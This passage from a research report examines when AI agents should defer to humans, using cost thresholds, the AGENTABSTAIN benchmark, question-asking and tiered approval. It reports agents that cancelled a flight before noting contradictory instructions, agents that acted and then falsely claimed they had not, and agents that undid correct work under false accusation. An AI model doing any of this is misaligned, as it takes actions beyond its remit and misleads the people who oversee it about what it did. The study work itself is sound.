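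Gupta first tested a simple word-based classifier (logistic regression) trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. When the classifier routed every ticket, the cost was 0.763 per ticket. Of five candidate thresholds, 0.60 did best on separate calibration data, and it lowered the cost on the test tickets to 0.472. At that threshold, the classifier routed 70.5% of tickets, and wrong decisions fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets.

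The best threshold was below 80% because the classifier's confidence scores were lower than its accuracy. Gupta's figures imply that it was right on about 88% of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.80. Using the 80% threshold on the raw scores cost 0.556 per ticket, 18% more than using the fitted threshold.

Gupta then varied the cost of a person's decision from 0.5 to 2 and the cost of a wrong decision from 2 to 20. The 16 combinations give 12 different cost ratios. The next table shows eight of these ratios, with thresholds from a finer search on the calibration data. Savings are relative to routing everything automatically or deferring everything, whichever costs less.

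| R | Break-even confidence | Chosen threshold | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | route everything | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.39 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.55 | 27.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.65 | 36.9% |
| 6.7 | 85% | 0.65 | 47.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.71 | 41.4% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.79 | 31.6% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 0.88 | 25.2% |

Abstention saved money in 14 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were R = 1, where deferring has no advantage, and R = 1.33, where the chosen threshold cost 0.2% more than routing every ticket. The choice of threshold varied much more across the combinations. The classifier scored 47% of tickets between 0.50 and 0.90, so a help desk that knew only that R was between about 3 and 40 could not tell whether to route or defer nearly half of its tickets.

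The four language models in the study did much worse. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples in the prompt, was right on 47.7% of 1,000 test tickets, compared with 87.9% for the best trained classifier. GPT-4o-mini with examples stated 100% confidence for every ticket and was right on 45.9%. After Gupta recalibrated the scores, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt never reached 80% confidence, so the program deferred every ticket for those seven. The eighth, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, routed 19 tickets, all correctly, which saved less than 2% of the cost of deferring everything.

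Gupta did not repeat the language-model test with other costs, but some of the outcomes can be inferred. The seven combinations that defer everything at R = 5 would still do so at any higher R, because raising R makes the threshold stricter. GPT-4o-mini with examples has the same recalibrated confidence, 48%, for every ticket, so the program would route every ticket if R were below 1.9 and none if it were above.

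The four models were small or old and were given only the department names and at most 24 examples, so this result doesn't show that language models are unsuited to routing tickets.

### Noticing a reason to stop

Agents that use tools may also find a reason to defer only after they have started working. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with tools for things like e-mail, bookings and bank transfers. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task is identical except for a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool, so the agent should refuse or ask. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

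The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7%. Models were much better at acting when they should (80.6%) than at holding back when they should (59.1%).

About half of the pairs ask the agent to change something, such as deleting a file, and the rest ask only for information. Wrong changes usually do more harm than wrong reports, so a cost-based rule would defer more often on tasks that involve a change. The models took no extra care with these tasks, correctly holding back on 58.5% of them and on 61.8% of the others.

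The benchmark includes no stated costs, and holding back on the altered tasks is right at almost any plausible R, so it tests whether an agent recognises a reason to stop, not whether it applies the right threshold. But an agent that overlooks a contradiction will also underestimate its chance of error, and no threshold can correct for that. When the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after that reason had already appeared in a tool's output to the agent.

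Some agents also stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which agents should have held back, they acted and then claimed they had not.

### Errors over several steps

The flight example shows why the one-shot rule is not enough for agents. Cancelling a flight does little harm if the new seat is already reserved, but a lot if no seat turns out to be available. R therefore depends on the order of the steps as well as on the type of action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the general point that an early irreversible action can determine which corrections remain possible, so the cost of that action includes all its later consequences.

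Applying the threshold to each step separately can also lead an agent to act when it should defer. Suppose R is 100 for a whole task of ten steps, and each step has a 0.5% chance of error. Every step is below the 1% limit, but if any error ruins the task and errors are independent, the task fails 4.9% of the time. The expected cost of acting is then 4.9 times the cost of deferring, so the agent should have handed over the task at the start.

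*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. For example, if each of ten steps fails 0.5% of the time, the task fails 0.5% of the time when all the errors occur in the same runs, and 5% of the time when they never coincide. The paper reports linked errors in real runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently predict success better than a simple baseline based on the step number. A company should therefore measure failure rates for whole tasks instead of multiplying the rates for individual steps.

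*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold that changes during the work. A junior agent succeeds with probability b, and a senior one, to whom it can pass the task, succeeds with probability q. A failure costs L, passing the task on costs γ, and each of the n remaining steps costs κ. The junior agent should pass the task on when

b < q − γ/L + nκ/L.

The threshold falls as the agent gets closer to finishing, because continuing becomes cheaper. If the senior agent never errs and no steps remain, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/R.

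The formula also limits how cautious an agent should be. As L grows, the threshold approaches q instead of 100%, because the senior agent's mistakes become more expensive too. Likewise, if a human reviewer gets 1% of the deferred tasks wrong and those mistakes cost as much as the agent's, a deferral costs at least 1% as much as an error, so R can't exceed 100. A company that knows its reviewers' error rate can therefore cap R without knowing what an error costs. With a cap of 100, the agent in the 10,000-task example should always act on groups A and B.

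### Asking a question first

An agent can also ask a question and then continue the work itself. Suppose a question costs 0.2 deferrals and its answer lowers the error probability of a group C task from 3% to 0.2%. The expected costs, in units of one deferral, are:

- act: 0.03R
- defer: 1
- ask, then act: 0.2 + 0.002R

Asking is the best option for every R between about 7 and 400. If the agent couldn't ask, it would have to know whether R was above or below 33. A quick, informative question can therefore settle a contested case without anyone finding out R. The agent could also ask about how bad an error would be, for example whether anyone still needs a folder.

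In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines, including confidence thresholds. It led by up to 1.36 utility points when the penalty for asking was high.

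A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle. A solver computes how much worse the agent's plan could be if a fact stayed hidden. Control tasks include hidden facts that don't change the best plan, so an agent that asks about everything would ask unnecessary questions.

When an agent does hand over a task, explaining why can make the deferral easier to resolve. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialised agents in an online-shop assistant to report why they could not handle a request, for instance because information was missing or another agent should take it. A coordinating agent could then ask the user or redirect the request. The share of requests with a correct response rose from 68.5% to 78.9%.

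### One range or several?

Companies already require more approval for some kinds of action than for others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three levels of approval. The agent reads files without asking, gives the user a short time to cancel medium-risk actions, and waits for permission before irreversible or expensive ones. These levels group actions by rough cost, without assigning numbers.

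Separate ranges can remove contested cases that a single range creates. Suppose that in each group of the 10,000-task example, half the tasks involve changes that are easy to undo, with R between 6 and 30, and half involve changes that are hard to undo, with R between 250 and 1,500. A single range would have to run from 6 to 1,500, which would leave all 3,500 tasks in groups B and C contested. With separate ranges, no task is contested. The agent should act on groups A, B and C when a change is easy to undo, and only on group A when it is hard to undo.

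Using the same setting for all changes would add a large cost, whichever setting was used. Acting only on group A would add the cost of 925 to 1,585 deferrals for the changes that are easy to undo. Acting on groups A, B and C would add the cost of at least 5,125 deferrals for the other changes, and up to 39,500 if R were 1,500.

One threshold is enough only if all the actions have similar cost ranges or the agent's error probabilities lie outside the combined range. Most agents that can both read files and make payments will need several thresholds. But more categories of action are not always better. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they can do, and warns that coarse categories block safe actions while very fine ones are hard to maintain. Too many requests for approval also lead people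 to click "approve" without reading, which makes each deferral less useful. And each category with a high R needs its own large test, since thousands of correct file searches are little evidence that the agent will handle payments correctly.

The company should enforce the categories outside the model, because the models in AGENTABSTAIN took no extra care with changes. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested such a control on agents that undo correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed the request a second time. It cut unnecessary corrections by about 72% in tests with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. A written rule requiring evidence before any reversal cut them by about 69%. Models may therefore follow a concrete condition more reliably than a cost ratio.

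Deferral costs are often easy to estimate for each category. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly wage. Error costs can vary widely even within a category, but sometimes the agent can read them from the task. If a deferral costs €5 and a wrong payment loses the full amount, the agent can accept up to a 10% chance of error on a €50 invoice but only 0.01% on one for €50,000.
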